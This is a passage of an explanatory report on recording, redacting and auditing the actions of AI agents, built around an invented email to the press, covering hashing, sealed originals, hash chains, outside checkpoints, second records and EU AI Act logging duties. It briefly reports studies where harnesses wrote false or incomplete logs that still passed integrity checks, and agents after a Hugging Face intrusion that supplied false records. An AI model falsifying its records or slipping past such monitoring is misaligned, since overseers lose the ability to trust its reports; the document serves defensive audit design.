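- It looks for assignments such as `PASSWORD=` in tool arguments, tool results and system prompts, but not in the model's own text.
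- The placeholders are permanent, and Grafana stores no way back to the original values.

The documentation also contradicts itself about text that the model writes. One passage describes a check of all the model's text and reasoning, but according to another, the component doesn't scan generated text. A customer can find out which is correct by putting a fake key into a test conversation and checking the log.

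Grafana offers a second layer, called guards, that covers some of the missing categories. Guards act on a request before it reaches the model, so they also change what the model receives. One type uses patterns that the customer writes. The documentation's example for US phone numbers matches `415-555-0134` but would miss `(415) 555-0134`, and its example for social security numbers would miss one written without hyphens. Another type uses a language model to find personal data, which catches an address written in ordinary prose but requires an extra model call each time. If a guard has altered a request, the trace should record that, or an investigator may think the agent ignored information it never received.

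Masking can also remove too much. Once a developer enables the component, it masks email addresses by default. The document agent's work involved one outside lawyer. The lawyer's address and the press's address would both become `[REDACTED:email-address]`, so a reviewer could not tell the proper emails from the one to the press that caused the trouble.

### Pseudonyms and hashes

Consistent pseudonyms avoid that problem because the lawyer and the press each get their own label, which stays the same throughout. An investigator can see that five emails went to `contact-3` and one to `contact-12` without knowing who either is. Whoever holds the lookup table can supply the names.

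Anyone who steals the table linking pseudonyms to names can also identify the people in the traces. Pseudonyms also fail when the surrounding details identify someone. If only one employee works on a matter, calling that employee `person-17` hides very little from colleagues. The software also has to recognise every form of a name. It may replace `user:alvarez` but miss "ask Alvarez" in the next line.

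Hashing removes the need for a lookup table, but a plain hash protects guessable values poorly. An attacker can hash every possible original value and look for a match in the log, as with short passwords.

A US social security number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion of them. A computer that tries ten million a second would get through them all in 100 seconds. Trying every ten-digit phone number would take about 17 minutes. An attacker with a list of staff email addresses at a 400-person firm could try them all almost instantly.

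An attachment's fingerprint can reveal what was sent for the same reason. Someone who already has a copy of a document can hash it and confirm that the agent sent it. If a letter follows a fixed template and only the amount changes, an attacker who can reproduce the file exactly could try every plausible amount until the fingerprint matches.

Adding a random value to each item before hashing it, known as salting, stops attackers from using lists of hashes computed in advance. They can still guess the original values if the log stores the salt beside the hash. If every entry has a different salt, investigators also can no longer match entries by their hashes.

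A keyed hash is better. The calculation takes a secret key as well as the value:

plain hash = H(value)

keyed hash = HMAC(key, value)

HMAC is a standard way to combine a hash with a secret key. An attacker without the key can still list every possible social security number but can't test the guesses. The same value and key always give the same result, so an investigator can still follow an address through the log.

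Keyed hashes have their own weaknesses:

- A stolen key makes them no better than plain hashes.
- When the firm changes the key, new entries no longer match old ones.
- `Press@Example.net` and `press@example.net` give different results unless the software first puts addresses into a standard form.
- Anyone who can ask the hashing service to process a value can use it to test guesses, so the firm has to restrict and log those requests.
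- Frequency gives things away. The address that appears 200 times a month probably belongs to the firm's largest client.

A firm can also break a comparison between two logs by changing only one of them. Part of the evidence that the document agent sent the March email is that the attachment's fingerprint in the agent's log matches the one in the mail gateway's log. If the harness switched to keyed hashes and the gateway did not, the fingerprints of the same file would no longer match.

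### Encryption with controlled re-identification

Unlike a hash, encryption lets an authorised person recover the exact original. The software encrypts a field before storing it, and someone outside the log team holds the decryption key. When an investigator has a good reason to know who `person-17` is, the keyholder decrypts that field.

Most encryption produces a different result each time it encrypts the same address, to hide repeats. A firm that also wants to link entries containing the same address can store a keyed hash next to the encrypted value.

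The protection encryption gives depends on who can use the decryption key. If the analysts' dashboard decrypts every field automatically, anyone who takes over an analyst's account can read everything. If the firm loses the key, it loses the evidence too. Some firms deliberately destroy a key to delete data, because this also makes forgotten backups unreadable. They should first check that no investigation still needs the data.

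### Separate views for separate readers

A firm can also keep one full trace and show different parts of it to different people. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that one trace rarely suits everybody, because a full version may expose sensitive data and a summary may omit the evidence somebody needs to challenge a decision. They recommend views for particular roles, all tied to the same action identifier and source record.

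For the email of 6 March (`tx-23`), the views might contain:

| Reader | View |
|---|---|
| Security analyst | The recipient, the token's identifier, the outcome, and any similar emails |
| Compliance reviewer | Fingerprints of the recipient and attachment, the policy version, the approval, and any matching grant |
| Alvarez | The request, what the agent sent, and what the firm can still correct |
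| Client named in the attachment | What the agent disclosed and to whom, on whose authority, and whom to contact at the firm |

The shared identifier lets these people refer to the same action. If the client complains about `tx-23`, the analyst can open that action without asking for a copy of the client's view.

Firms seem to give little thought to the client's view. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers, manuals and other sources about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring traces, but only one clearly described a way for affected people to challenge an action. Companies may have such procedures without publishing them, so these counts cover only what is public.

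Hiding data in a dashboard view does not protect the stored trace, so an attacker who copies the storage gets all of it. Ordinary features such as search can also reveal hidden data. If a reviewer who cannot see a client's name can still search for it, the number of results may reveal that the client appears in the trace.

### One trace redacted three ways

The trace below is invented to fit the email of 6 March. Its harness logs a complete bearer token, which is a mistake. All three redacted versions keep the times and the identifier `tx-23`.

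- **Version A** omits content.
- **Version B** masks patterns like those in Grafana's list.
- **Version C** uses pseudonyms for people and files, keyed hashes for addresses and attachments, and encryption for free text. It replaces the token with its identifier.

| Entry | Original | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | `user:alvarez`: "Send the Okafor statement to everyone on the list" | `user:alvarez`, 49 characters | Same as original | `person-17`, encrypted text |
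| File read | `contacts.txt`: "press@example.net. The portal password is Heron-42" | A file | `contacts.txt`: "[REDACTED:email-address]. The portal password is Heron-42" | `doc-208`, encrypted text, contains `addr-51c7` |
| Email | `okafor-statement.pdf` to `press@example.net` | An email | `okafor-statement.pdf` to `[REDACTED:email-address]` | `file-b06e` to `addr-51c7`, outside the firm |
| Credential | The complete token | Nothing | `[REDACTED:bearer-token]` | `tok-9d02` |
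| Approval | `user:alvarez` clicked "OK" in the chat | `user:alvarez` approved | Same as original | `person-17` clicked "OK" in the chat |
| Result | Mail service accepted the email | Success | Same as original | Same as original |

Version B hides the recipient, which the investigator needs, but leaves the client's name and a working password visible. "The portal password is Heron-42" matches none of the patterns because it contains no equals sign and no well-known type of key.

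Taken alone, each version answers the three main questions to a different extent:

| Question | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent attempt? | Partly: it sent an email | Partly: it sent Okafor's statement to somebody | Yes: it sent a particular file to a particular outside address, and a keyholder can identify them |
| Which credentials did it use? | No | No: only the type | Yes: the identifier leads to the authorization server's log |
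| Who was responsible? | Partly: Alvarez's account made a request and approved something | Partly: the request's wording is also available | Partly: a keyholder can identify the account and read the request |

No version fully shows who was responsible, because even the original doesn't record who configured the agent or whether Alvarez read the address.

Version C lets an investigator form a theory about where the address came from without reading the client's papers. `addr-51c7` appears in the file and then in the email, so the agent probably got the address from the contact list.

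It also contains the words "outside the firm", which the software has to add before it hashes the address. P-7 applies only to external emails, and nobody can tell from `addr-51c7` whether the address is external. A firm should check which facts its rules depend on and record them before it hides the values that reveal them. The reviewer can check whether a grant covered the email only if the authorization server's log has the recipient and attachment in the same hashed form.

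The mail gateway's log could fill some of the gaps in version A, since it shares the identifier `tx-23` and records the recipient's address. That helps the investigator, but it also means that anyone with access to both logs can recover an address removed from the trace.

### Redacting before storage or on viewing

A firm that redacts traces before storing them never keeps the sensitive text, so a thief can't take it from the log. But any redaction mistake is permanent. If the firm discovers in April that a badly written redaction pattern deleted every recipient's address in March, the compliance officer can correct the pattern but can't restore the missing addresses to the March records.

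With redaction on viewing, the firm stores the full trace and removes sensitive material when somebody opens it. If a redaction pattern turns out to be wrong, the firm can fix it and show the old records again. It can also answer questions that nobody thought of when the agent ran. But all the sensitive text stays in storage, which attackers reached at Cursor and may have reached at Warp.

The Cursor case also shows that controlling how traces are viewed is not enough. The attacker took files from storage that Cursor used to share data with a supplier, so no dashboard setting would have helped. A firm that keeps full traces needs to redact every copy it sends elsewhere, including exports for suppliers, training data and attachments to support tickets.

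A firm should not store passwords or tokens, because an investigator can learn nearly as much from a fingerprint or identifier. Prompts and documents are harder to replace, so the firm could reasonably keep or redact them. Either way, it should avoid editing stored entries afterwards, since that can look like tampering.

### How much should a firm collect?

One privacy argument for collecting less is that hardly any of the agent sessions a company like Uber records each day can lead to an investigation. Full recording would keep every employee's words, and the details of any clients they mention, for the sake of those few sessions. Okafor, for instance, never used the document agent and may not know that it exists.

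Employees have a further reason to object, because they ask agents things they would not put in an email to their manager, such as how to respond to a complaint about them or how to use software they are supposed to know already. A manager could also use the log to count requests, measure pauses, or compare how quickly people approve messages. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues which found that record-keeping for accountability can change how organisations work, raise concerns about surveillance and meet resistance. Employees who distrust the firm's log may turn to a personal account on another service, where the firm gets no evidence.

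Investigators reply that nobody knows in advance which detail will matter. In the OALABS case, old sessions about website design helped separate the developer's work from the attacker's, and a log of only suspicious commands would have left those sessions out.

A fuller record can also protect employees. If a file from outside the firm contained the instruction to write to the press, version A would show only that a request and an approval came from Alvarez's account. Alvarez would need the missing content to prove that the instruction came from the file.

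The investigators have the better argument for keeping facts such as the recipient, credential, policy decision and approval, which reveal relatively little and are hard to reconstruct. A firm should keep these for every action that changes something outside the agent. The privacy argument is stronger for free text, which reveals the most and which investigators rarely open. Firms should also ban the use of traces to assess performance and tell employees so, because redaction does not stop a manager with legitimate access from using the traces for another purpose.

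### Sealed originals

A compromise is to give staff a redacted trace for daily work and keep the full text encrypted in a separate store. It could work like this:

1. The harness encrypts each full entry with a public key, which can lock data but not unlock it. The matching private key is kept on a separate system, so a thief who takes over the harness can't read old entries.
2. Analysts and reviewers use a version like C.
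3. An investigator who needs more asks for particular entries, such as those under `tx-23`, and gives a reason and a case number.
4. A second person, preferably outside the security team, approves or refuses the request.
5. The system decrypts only those entries and records who opened them, when and why.
6. Somebody reviews these records regularly and asks about any that look odd.

This suits traces that a firm keeps only as evidence. It wouldn't have helped with the traces Cursor shared, because a supplier can't train a model on text it can't read.

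The most serious drawback is delay. A security analyst may have only minutes to stop an agent, and the person who approves access may be asleep. Most firms would need an emergency procedure that opens the sealed entries at once and reviews the reason later. If analysts used that procedure every day, sealing the entries would no longer restrict access to them.

Searching is harder too. An investigator can look for `addr-51c7` in the redacted trace but can't search the encrypted text for other mentions of the press. The firm has to decide in advance which values to hash for searching, or decrypt many sessions to find one.

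The firm also has to pay for a second store, protect the private key and train people to judge requests. The record of who opened what is sensitive because it shows whom the firm is investigating. The firm holds the private key to evidence about its own conduct, so an outside auditor who receives only the redacted version has to trust that the firm removed nothing important.

### Declaring what a redaction removed

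The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face intrusion offers one way to deal with that problem. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though the agents were often unreliable. Under the access terms, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general account of the investigation's scope and terms. In a redaction summary at the top of the report, Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from what the report notes explicitly, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

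The statement is useful because the investigators who made it knew what OpenAI had removed from their draft, and OpenAI did not write their conclusions. The investigators and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each removal, and readers can learn from the statement whether there was anything important they could not agree to describe.

The report also marks many changes where they occur. Curly brackets mark where the investigators paraphrased an agent's reasoning, and angle brackets mark parts they were unsure how to interpret. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning word for word, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. In one agent's name, `[big]` replaces a part that OpenAI considered commercially sensitive. Readers can still follow that agent through the report, as they could with any consistent pseudonym.

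An obvious criticism of the terms is that the company under investigation decided what the public could read. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made edits in response. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their desire not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models for the work, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

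A company might have refused access on stricter terms, and a report with declared removals is much better than no report. But the statement covers only what was important to the investigators' conclusions, so a reader with a different question can't tell whether OpenAI removed the answer. It would help to state how many passages the company removed or paraphrased, and why, and to let a second outsider compare the original and redacted versions.

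A firm can use the same idea on a smaller scale. If it gave version C to an outside auditor, it could attach a note like this:

The firm replaced the names of one employee and one client, an email address, two file names and an access token. It also encrypted the request and the contents of one file. The head of internal audit compared the redacted copy with the original. The changes do not affect the finding that no grant matched the email, but they prevent a reader from judging how confidential the attachment was.

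## Testing whether the records are complete and trustworthy

An outside auditor who receives a firm's log needs to know whether it has integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its entries unnoticed, and whether it was complete to begin with, meaning that it contained every relevant event. Firms can protect integrity with well-established techniques, but these do very little to ensure completeness.

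### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on a four-step scale:

- **Level 0, none:** anyone with access can change entries without leaving a sign.
- **Level 1, append-only:** the storage accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones.
- **Level 2, hash-chained:** each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an entry breaks the link to the next.
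- **Level 3, signed:** a private key signs the entries or batches of them, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures.

Append-only storage is only as reliable as whoever controls its settings. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log run by the operator may reveal tampering, but that outsiders still have to trust the operator.

A firm can make an old log more trustworthy by signing it later, but only from that point on. If the document agent's March log was an editable file until the firm signed it in April, the signature shows that nobody has changed the file since April, but not whether anyone changed it before then.

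### A three-entry hash chain

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls from a separate machine, gives each log entry a sequence number and calculates its hash like this:

hash of entry = SHA-256(hash of previous entry, sequence number, contents)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function that produces 64 characters. The invented hashes below have four to make them easier to compare.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
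|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email `tx-19`, grant `g-5531` | `0000` | `a41c` |
| 2 | Email `tx-23` to `press@example.net`, confirmed in chat | `a41c` | `7be2` |
| 3 | Another email, with no grant listed | `7be2` | `d903` |

Suppose somebody wants to hide the email to the press by changing the recipient in entry 2 to the outside lawyer:

1. They change only the address. A checker recalculates the hash of entry 2 and gets `15f8`, which does not match the stored `7be2`.
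2. They replace the stored hash with `15f8`. Entry 2 now looks correct, but entry 3 still lists `7be2` as the previous hash.
3. They correct entry 3 as well, which changes its own hash to `c66a`. Now every link matches, and the chain passes the check.

The only remaining sign of the change is that the chain ends in `c66a` instead of `d903`. Only someone who kept a copy of `d903` can notice that. The same is true if somebody deletes entry 3, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves.

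A firm can also erase old content without breaking the chain if it plans for this. *aiAuthZ* makes this possible by calculating its hashes from fingerprints of the content rather than from the encrypted content itself, and the erasure becomes a new entry. The fingerprints remain in the log, so they need the same protection against guessing as any other hash of an address or a standard letter.

### Signatures and outside checkpoints

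A signature stops an intruder who lacks the key from rewriting the chain, but anyone who holds the key, usually including the firm that keeps the log, can rewrite the entries and sign them again.

A checkpoint, which is a dated copy of the latest hash kept by somebody outside the firm, solves this problem. If the firm had sent `d903` to its auditor at the end of March, the auditor could compare it with the log in April and see that the log had changed. The hash reveals almost nothing about the emails, so the firm can share it freely. Checkpoints do not protect entries written since the last one, so a firm that sends one each night could still rewrite today's entries. Nian and colleagues' scale has no level for checkpoints, so two logs at level 3 can offer very different protection.

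*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, describes a log whose keeper doesn't have to be trusted. The keeper must publish a signed hash of the whole log whenever it adds an entry, and auditors can demand proof that the current log still contains the earlier one. Auditors also have to compare hashes with each other, because a dishonest keeper could show them different histories. Tampering will still go unnoticed if nobody makes these checks.

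Checking a long hash chain is slow because the auditor must read every entry between two checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach use a tree instead. The software hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the software supplies one neighbouring hash at each level, and a log of 80 million entries has about 27 levels. The proof was 3 KB in their prototype, compared with up to 800 MB for a hash chain. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* uses the same kind of tree for public logs of website certificates.

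### What a perfectly signed log can miss

| What happened | Hash chain | Signed hash chain | Signed hash chain with outside checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody edited one entry | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Somebody without the key rewrote the chain | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Somebody with the key rewrote the chain | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it, for entries before the last checkpoint |
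| The harness never recorded an event | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The harness recorded something false | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

In the last two rows, the log is inaccurate even though nobody tampered with it, because the harness wrote it that way and the cryptography preserved it unchanged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, acknowledges this limitation by explicitly listing completeness as a non-goal.

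Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the last two rows directly. They added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent's harness and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The log passed the hash-chain check in all 28 runs.

Ordinary software can leave similar gaps by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three together, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one vendor's model, rejected replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs. Most other harnesses did much better. Dai and colleagues checked 365 unaltered records and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

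A careful reader is not a reliable safeguard either. Dai and colleagues made one subtle change to each of 115 records and asked people and AI models whether anyone had altered them:

| Reader | Altered records it flagged | Unaltered records it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most changes, but largely because it tended to flag logs whether or not they had been changed. In 74% to 91% of runs, the same models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on. An investigator could easily mistake a convincing explanation of an incident for evidence that the log is accurate.

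### Comparing two records

To find an event that a log never contained, an investigator needs another source. Dai and colleagues placed a second recorder outside the harness. It logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They then compared the two records in both directions:

- An item in the outside record but not in the harness's log is an **omission**.
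- An item in the harness's log but not in the outside record is a **fabrication** or an **alteration**.

The fairest test used rules fixed before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but under the rules set in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records, mostly because a tool's last output never goes back to the model. Extending the list of exceptions reduced the false alarms to one. A firm will probably need to make similar adjustments.

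The second recorder needs to cover both the model and the machine. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a software test's result from fail to pass before it reached either the model or the harness's log. The record of messages to the model also showed a pass, and only the machine's own record of how the test process had ended showed the failure.

The mail gateway's log is the second record of the document agent's emails. A reviewer could match the two logs by correlation identifier, recipient, attachment fingerprint and time. If an entry is only in the agent's log, it may be false, or the email may never have left or may have taken another route. If an entry is only in the gateway's log, the agent's log may have omitted the email, or somebody else may have used the account.

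Sequence numbers can also expose gaps. In the HANSARD design by Sardianos and colleagues, a separate witness numbers every event that passes through a channel, so an auditor who sees 41 followed by 43 knows that event 42 is missing. The witness has to assign the numbers. If the harness assigned them, an event it ignored would never get a number, and the sequence would look complete.

A firm can list planned work in advance. In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) signed a list of 30 test transactions before any of them ran. When they withheld the final record of one, their checking software returned "inconclusive" for coverage instead of treating the remaining 29 as the full set. A firm could do the same with a nightly job, which should run 31 times in March, but it can't list in advance the emails that employees will ask for.

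### Making a claim auditable

The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody can check this statement as written, because it doesn't specify a period, a version of the policy or the records that would settle it. They call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

| Element | The firm's claim about March |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: a person must approve, before sending, a grant that lists the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint |
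| Actions and period | Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and who writes them | The agent's log, written by the agent; the grant log, written by the authorization server; the delivery log, written by the mail gateway |
| Decision rule | How the reviewer will reach a verdict from those records |

The records must also be obtainable. The reviewer and the firm should agree on all four elements before anyone looks at the evidence. Otherwise, the firm could choose whichever definition makes the result look best. The new claim is narrower than the original statement because it leaves out emails without attachments. A customer who read only the original would expect more than the firm can show.

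The decision rule allows three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records show at least one action that broke the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for that period.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records cover every relevant action, and every one of them complied.
- **Undecidable:** anything else. The reviewer should also say which record is missing.

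Zhao and colleagues borrowed this approach from financial auditing, where auditors test separately whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded. They left out other parts of professional auditing, such as sampling and rules on the auditor's independence.

### The email case in five states

Zhao and colleagues apply the claim to five sets of evidence:

| State | Evidence | Verdict on the email |
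|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which allows email to any address and includes an approval step | No email to judge |
| B: `tx-19` | All three logs agree on the email; Alvarez's account approved the grant at 10:02:11 and the gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15 | Complied |
| C: `tx-23` | A confirmation in the chat, a delivery to the press, and no grant in a complete grant log | Violated P-7 |
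| D: `tx-31` | No grant or correlation identifier in the agent's log; the grant log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| E: fourth email | The agent's signed log passes its checks but lists three emails; the gateway shows four | Undecidable |

The configuration in state A shows what the agent could do, but not what it did. If a firm answers a customer's question with only a screenshot of its approval settings, which is the same kind of evidence, the customer still cannot tell whether the claim about March is true.

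The email `tx-19` complied because a valid grant covered its recipient and attachment. But the claim about all of March is still undecidable, because one compliant email is not enough to support it.

`tx-23` violates P-7, which requires a grant, because the chat confirmation doesn't count as one. This one violation contradicts the claim about every email, so the reviewer can reject the claim without resolving the other emails.

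The reviewer can find no grant for `tx-23` or `tx-31`, but the verdicts differ. The grant log for 6 March was complete, so nobody approved a grant for `tx-23`. The log for `tx-31` is missing, and a grant may have been lost with it, so that case is undecidable. The firm should still report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping.

The server has no grant for the fourth email, so the email broke P-7 if the agent sent it. But people can also use the account, and the claim does not cover emails they send. The signature on the agent's log does not settle who sent the email, because it shows only that the three entries are the ones the firm signed. The firm could have signed a rewritten log, since nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint.

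Without `tx-23`, it would have been impossible to reach a verdict on March. To support the claim, the firm would have to find the lost grant log, identify who sent the fourth email, show that the gateway's log was complete, and match each of the agent's deliveries to a grant.

### One missing field

The proof by Nian and colleagues about missing fields, which also covers gaps like the one in `tx-31`, rests on a simple condition. Let F be the set of fields that a reviewer needs in order to apply a policy, and let R be all the fields that survive in any relevant entry. The reviewer can decide whether the agent complied only if R contains everything in F:

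decidable only if F ⊆ R

If even one field in F is missing from every relevant entry, this condition fails and the policy is undecidable. Suppose the firm's logs recorded the recipients, time and grant for each of 10,000 emails, but not a fingerprint of the attachments. P-7 requires the attachment to match the grant, so the reviewer could not confirm that any of the emails complied.

Nian and colleagues say that this "is not a deep result", and the proof follows almost directly from the definition. It is still useful because a firm can apply it before anything goes wrong. The firm can list the fields each rule needs, compare them with a sample log, and add whatever is missing. Nian and colleagues also suggest measuring the share of policies that the records can decide:

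decidable policies ÷ all policies

The proposition requires every field in F for any verdict, which is sometimes too strict. An email sent without a grant violates P-7 whatever the attachment was. A firm should therefore keep separate lists of the fields that would prove a violation and the fields that would prove compliance. The compliance list is usually longer.

The result applies only to rules that software can check from recorded fields. A rule such as "do not disclose anything that could identify a client" requires someone to judge the text, so recording more fields will not determine whether the rule was followed.

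### Three conditions for supporting a claim

Zhao and colleagues add three conditions for claims about agents:

1. **An independent record covers every relevant action.** The agent and the team that runs it must not control this record.
2. **The approval covers the action's arguments.** For P-7, an independent record has to show that a person approved this recipient and this attachment.
3. **The reviewer checks completeness separately from integrity.** A valid signature is not evidence that the log contains everything.

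They prove that no reliable method can support a claim if these conditions are not met. The proof relies on a simplified model:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log. It may leave actions out but never invents them.
- Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record everything that passes through them, and the audited party cannot change their records.
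- If a signed-in account approves something, the account's owner approved it.

An agent that sent emails a and b in March, both with valid grants, would have the same log as one that also sent email c without a grant and left it out. The claim that every email had a valid grant is true only in the first case, but a reviewer who has only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

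The first condition follows from this argument because the gateway's log would contain c, so the reviewer could tell the two versions apart. The second follows in the same way from a version in which the agent's log records an approval of the email that nobody gave. For the third, the reviewer can add signatures and checkpoints to the agent's log, but both versions still produce the same valid signatures because c was never in that log.

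Supporting a claim is therefore harder than contradicting it, because a single violation and a complete grant log can contradict it, but support requires records that would have revealed any violation. Meeting the three conditions may still not be enough, for example if the agent can send email without going through the gateway.

### When an agent supplies false records

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action does not always hold. Dai and colleagues built a harness that invented actions, and after the intrusion into Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues found that some of the records the agents had supplied were false.

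The impossibility results still hold if the agent's log contains false entries, because such entries give a reviewer even less reason to rely on it. The finding against `tx-23` would be weaker, however. The gateway shows that somebody used the agent's account to send the email, but several people can use that account, so only the agent's log identifies the agent as the sender. The log is probably right, since the firm had no obvious reason to invent a violation by its own agent. The firm could remove this doubt for future emails by having the gateway record which client sent each one.

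An investigator should treat an agent's log as evidence that needs checking. The log is still the best place to find out what the user asked for, which files the agent opened and what it tried before an action succeeded. But any fact that decides the outcome should also appear in a record that the agent could not write to. If no such record exists, the investigator's report should say that the fact comes only from the agent's log.

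Investigators need to know who can write to the log, as well as who normally does. Even if a harness records events accurately, an investigator has to treat the files as if the agent had written them when they are saved in a folder the agent can edit. The harness should send each entry to another system immediately, using a credential that the agent never receives. In their strictest test, Dai and colleagues went further by giving each recorder a separate database role and blocking every network route except the one through the recorder.

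### Who counts as independent?

The mail gateway is independent of the document agent, but the same firm owns both. The gateway's records may satisfy the firm's compliance officer, but a customer who suspects the firm of hiding something would want a record from outside the firm.

The model's provider may have copies of the model calls that a firm can compare with its own record. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and each was identical to their own record. Providers may not keep these copies for long, so a firm should check the retention period in advance.

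The service that receives a request could also issue a receipt. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a record of what the agent asked it to do, encrypt it for the agent's owner, and publish it in a public log. The agent cannot forge these receipts because it never holds the service's key. The owner can verify each receipt but can't be certain of having all of them, since the log's operator could leave some out. Publishing receipts in several logs would make omissions harder to hide.

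Figuera concedes that no service has adopted the system and that services currently have little reason to. Related standards are at an early stage. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, which the IETF published in June 2026, describes public logs of signed statements. A separate draft submitted to the IETF would adapt this architecture to agents and require that omissions be detectable. For now, most firms will have to rely on their own gateways and whatever records their suppliers keep.

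### Cost and volume

A firm may object that keeping everything twice is too expensive. The measured computing costs are small:

| Method | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Second record outside the harness (Dai and colleagues) | At least 1.08 times the size of the original records; 2.78 times as they stored it |
| Receipts for test transactions (Zhu and Chang) | 0.021% of the model's running time and 9.9 KB per transaction |
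| Receipts from the receiving service (Figuera) | 467 bytes and about 0.45 milliseconds per call, without network time |

Based on Figuera's figures, 100,000 calls a day would produce about 47 MB of receipts, and one computer could verify them in roughly half a minute. All three measurements come from prototypes and don't include the larger costs of connecting old systems, managing keys and paying people to investigate mismatches.

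The volume of records is a more serious objection, because a claim about every action requires checking all of them. Software can do most of the matching, so people need to look only at entries that do not match. The rules Dai and colleagues wrote for each log format were only 15 to 26 lines long. But software can compare only data that somebody collected. Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, but their data still lacked a small fraction of the activity related to the attack.

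A second full record would also duplicate all the personal and confidential text in the first. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, which reduces the cost and the privacy risk. For P-7, the gateway could store the sender, recipient, fingerprint and time, but not the text of the email. A firm can begin by keeping second records of actions that are hard to undo, such as external emails and payments.

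### Actions that never leave the machine

Some actions don't create a second record by default. If the document agent edits a file on Alvarez's laptop, the edit doesn't pass through a gateway, and no outside service can issue a receipt for it.

The laptop's operating system can provide a partial substitute. *AgentSight* (2025) works outside the agent's own software to record both the agent's messages to its model and its actions on the machine. It uses eBPF, a way of running small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to delayed actions, such as when an agent writes a script that another program runs the next day. It labels the file with the model interaction that produced it, and the label carries over to the program that later uses the file. AgentLoupe slowed the observed software by less than 8% on average.

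A record like this is independent of the harness but not of the machine, so someone with full control of the laptop could disable the recorder or change its output. Sending each entry off the laptop as soon as it is written protects it from later tampering. A firm can get stronger evidence by running the agent in a virtual machine and recording its activity from outside that machine, though this does not suit an agent that has to work with the files on an employee's laptop.

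If none of these options is practical, the firm should narrow its claim. It can use the gateway to help test whether every external email in March complied with P-7. But it should not tell a customer that every action the agent took was logged, because those actions include edits on laptops that no second system observed.

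## What laws and standards require

Even a firm that claims only what it can prove may have to keep more records than it needs to support those claims. Laws can require it to create, keep and protect records, and to use them for reporting. Few of these laws mention AI agents. The European Union's AI Act has logging rules specifically for AI, but they don't cover most agents that do office work.

### Which agents the AI Act's logging rules cover

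The logging rules apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. There are two classes:

- **Annex III systems** are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as choosing between job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or managing critical infrastructure.
- **Annex I systems** are products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts, or safety components of those products.

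An agent that summarises files and sends email normally belongs to neither class. The same software could fall under Annex III if someone in the personnel department used it to rank job applicants. A firm should therefore classify each use of an agent, and check again when employees find new uses.

In July 2026 the EU narrowed the Annex I class. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that a system does not perform a safety function if it serves only a purpose such as user assistance, automation or convenience. The change doesn't help the firm that ranks applicants, because Annex III classifies systems by their use.

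The AI Act gives most duties to providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines both. A **provider** develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A **deployer** uses a system under its own authority. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a firm that builds its own recruitment agent on a rented model may be both provider and deployer. The company that rents out the model is not necessarily the agent's provider.

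The duties start on different dates:

| Duty | Article | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|---|
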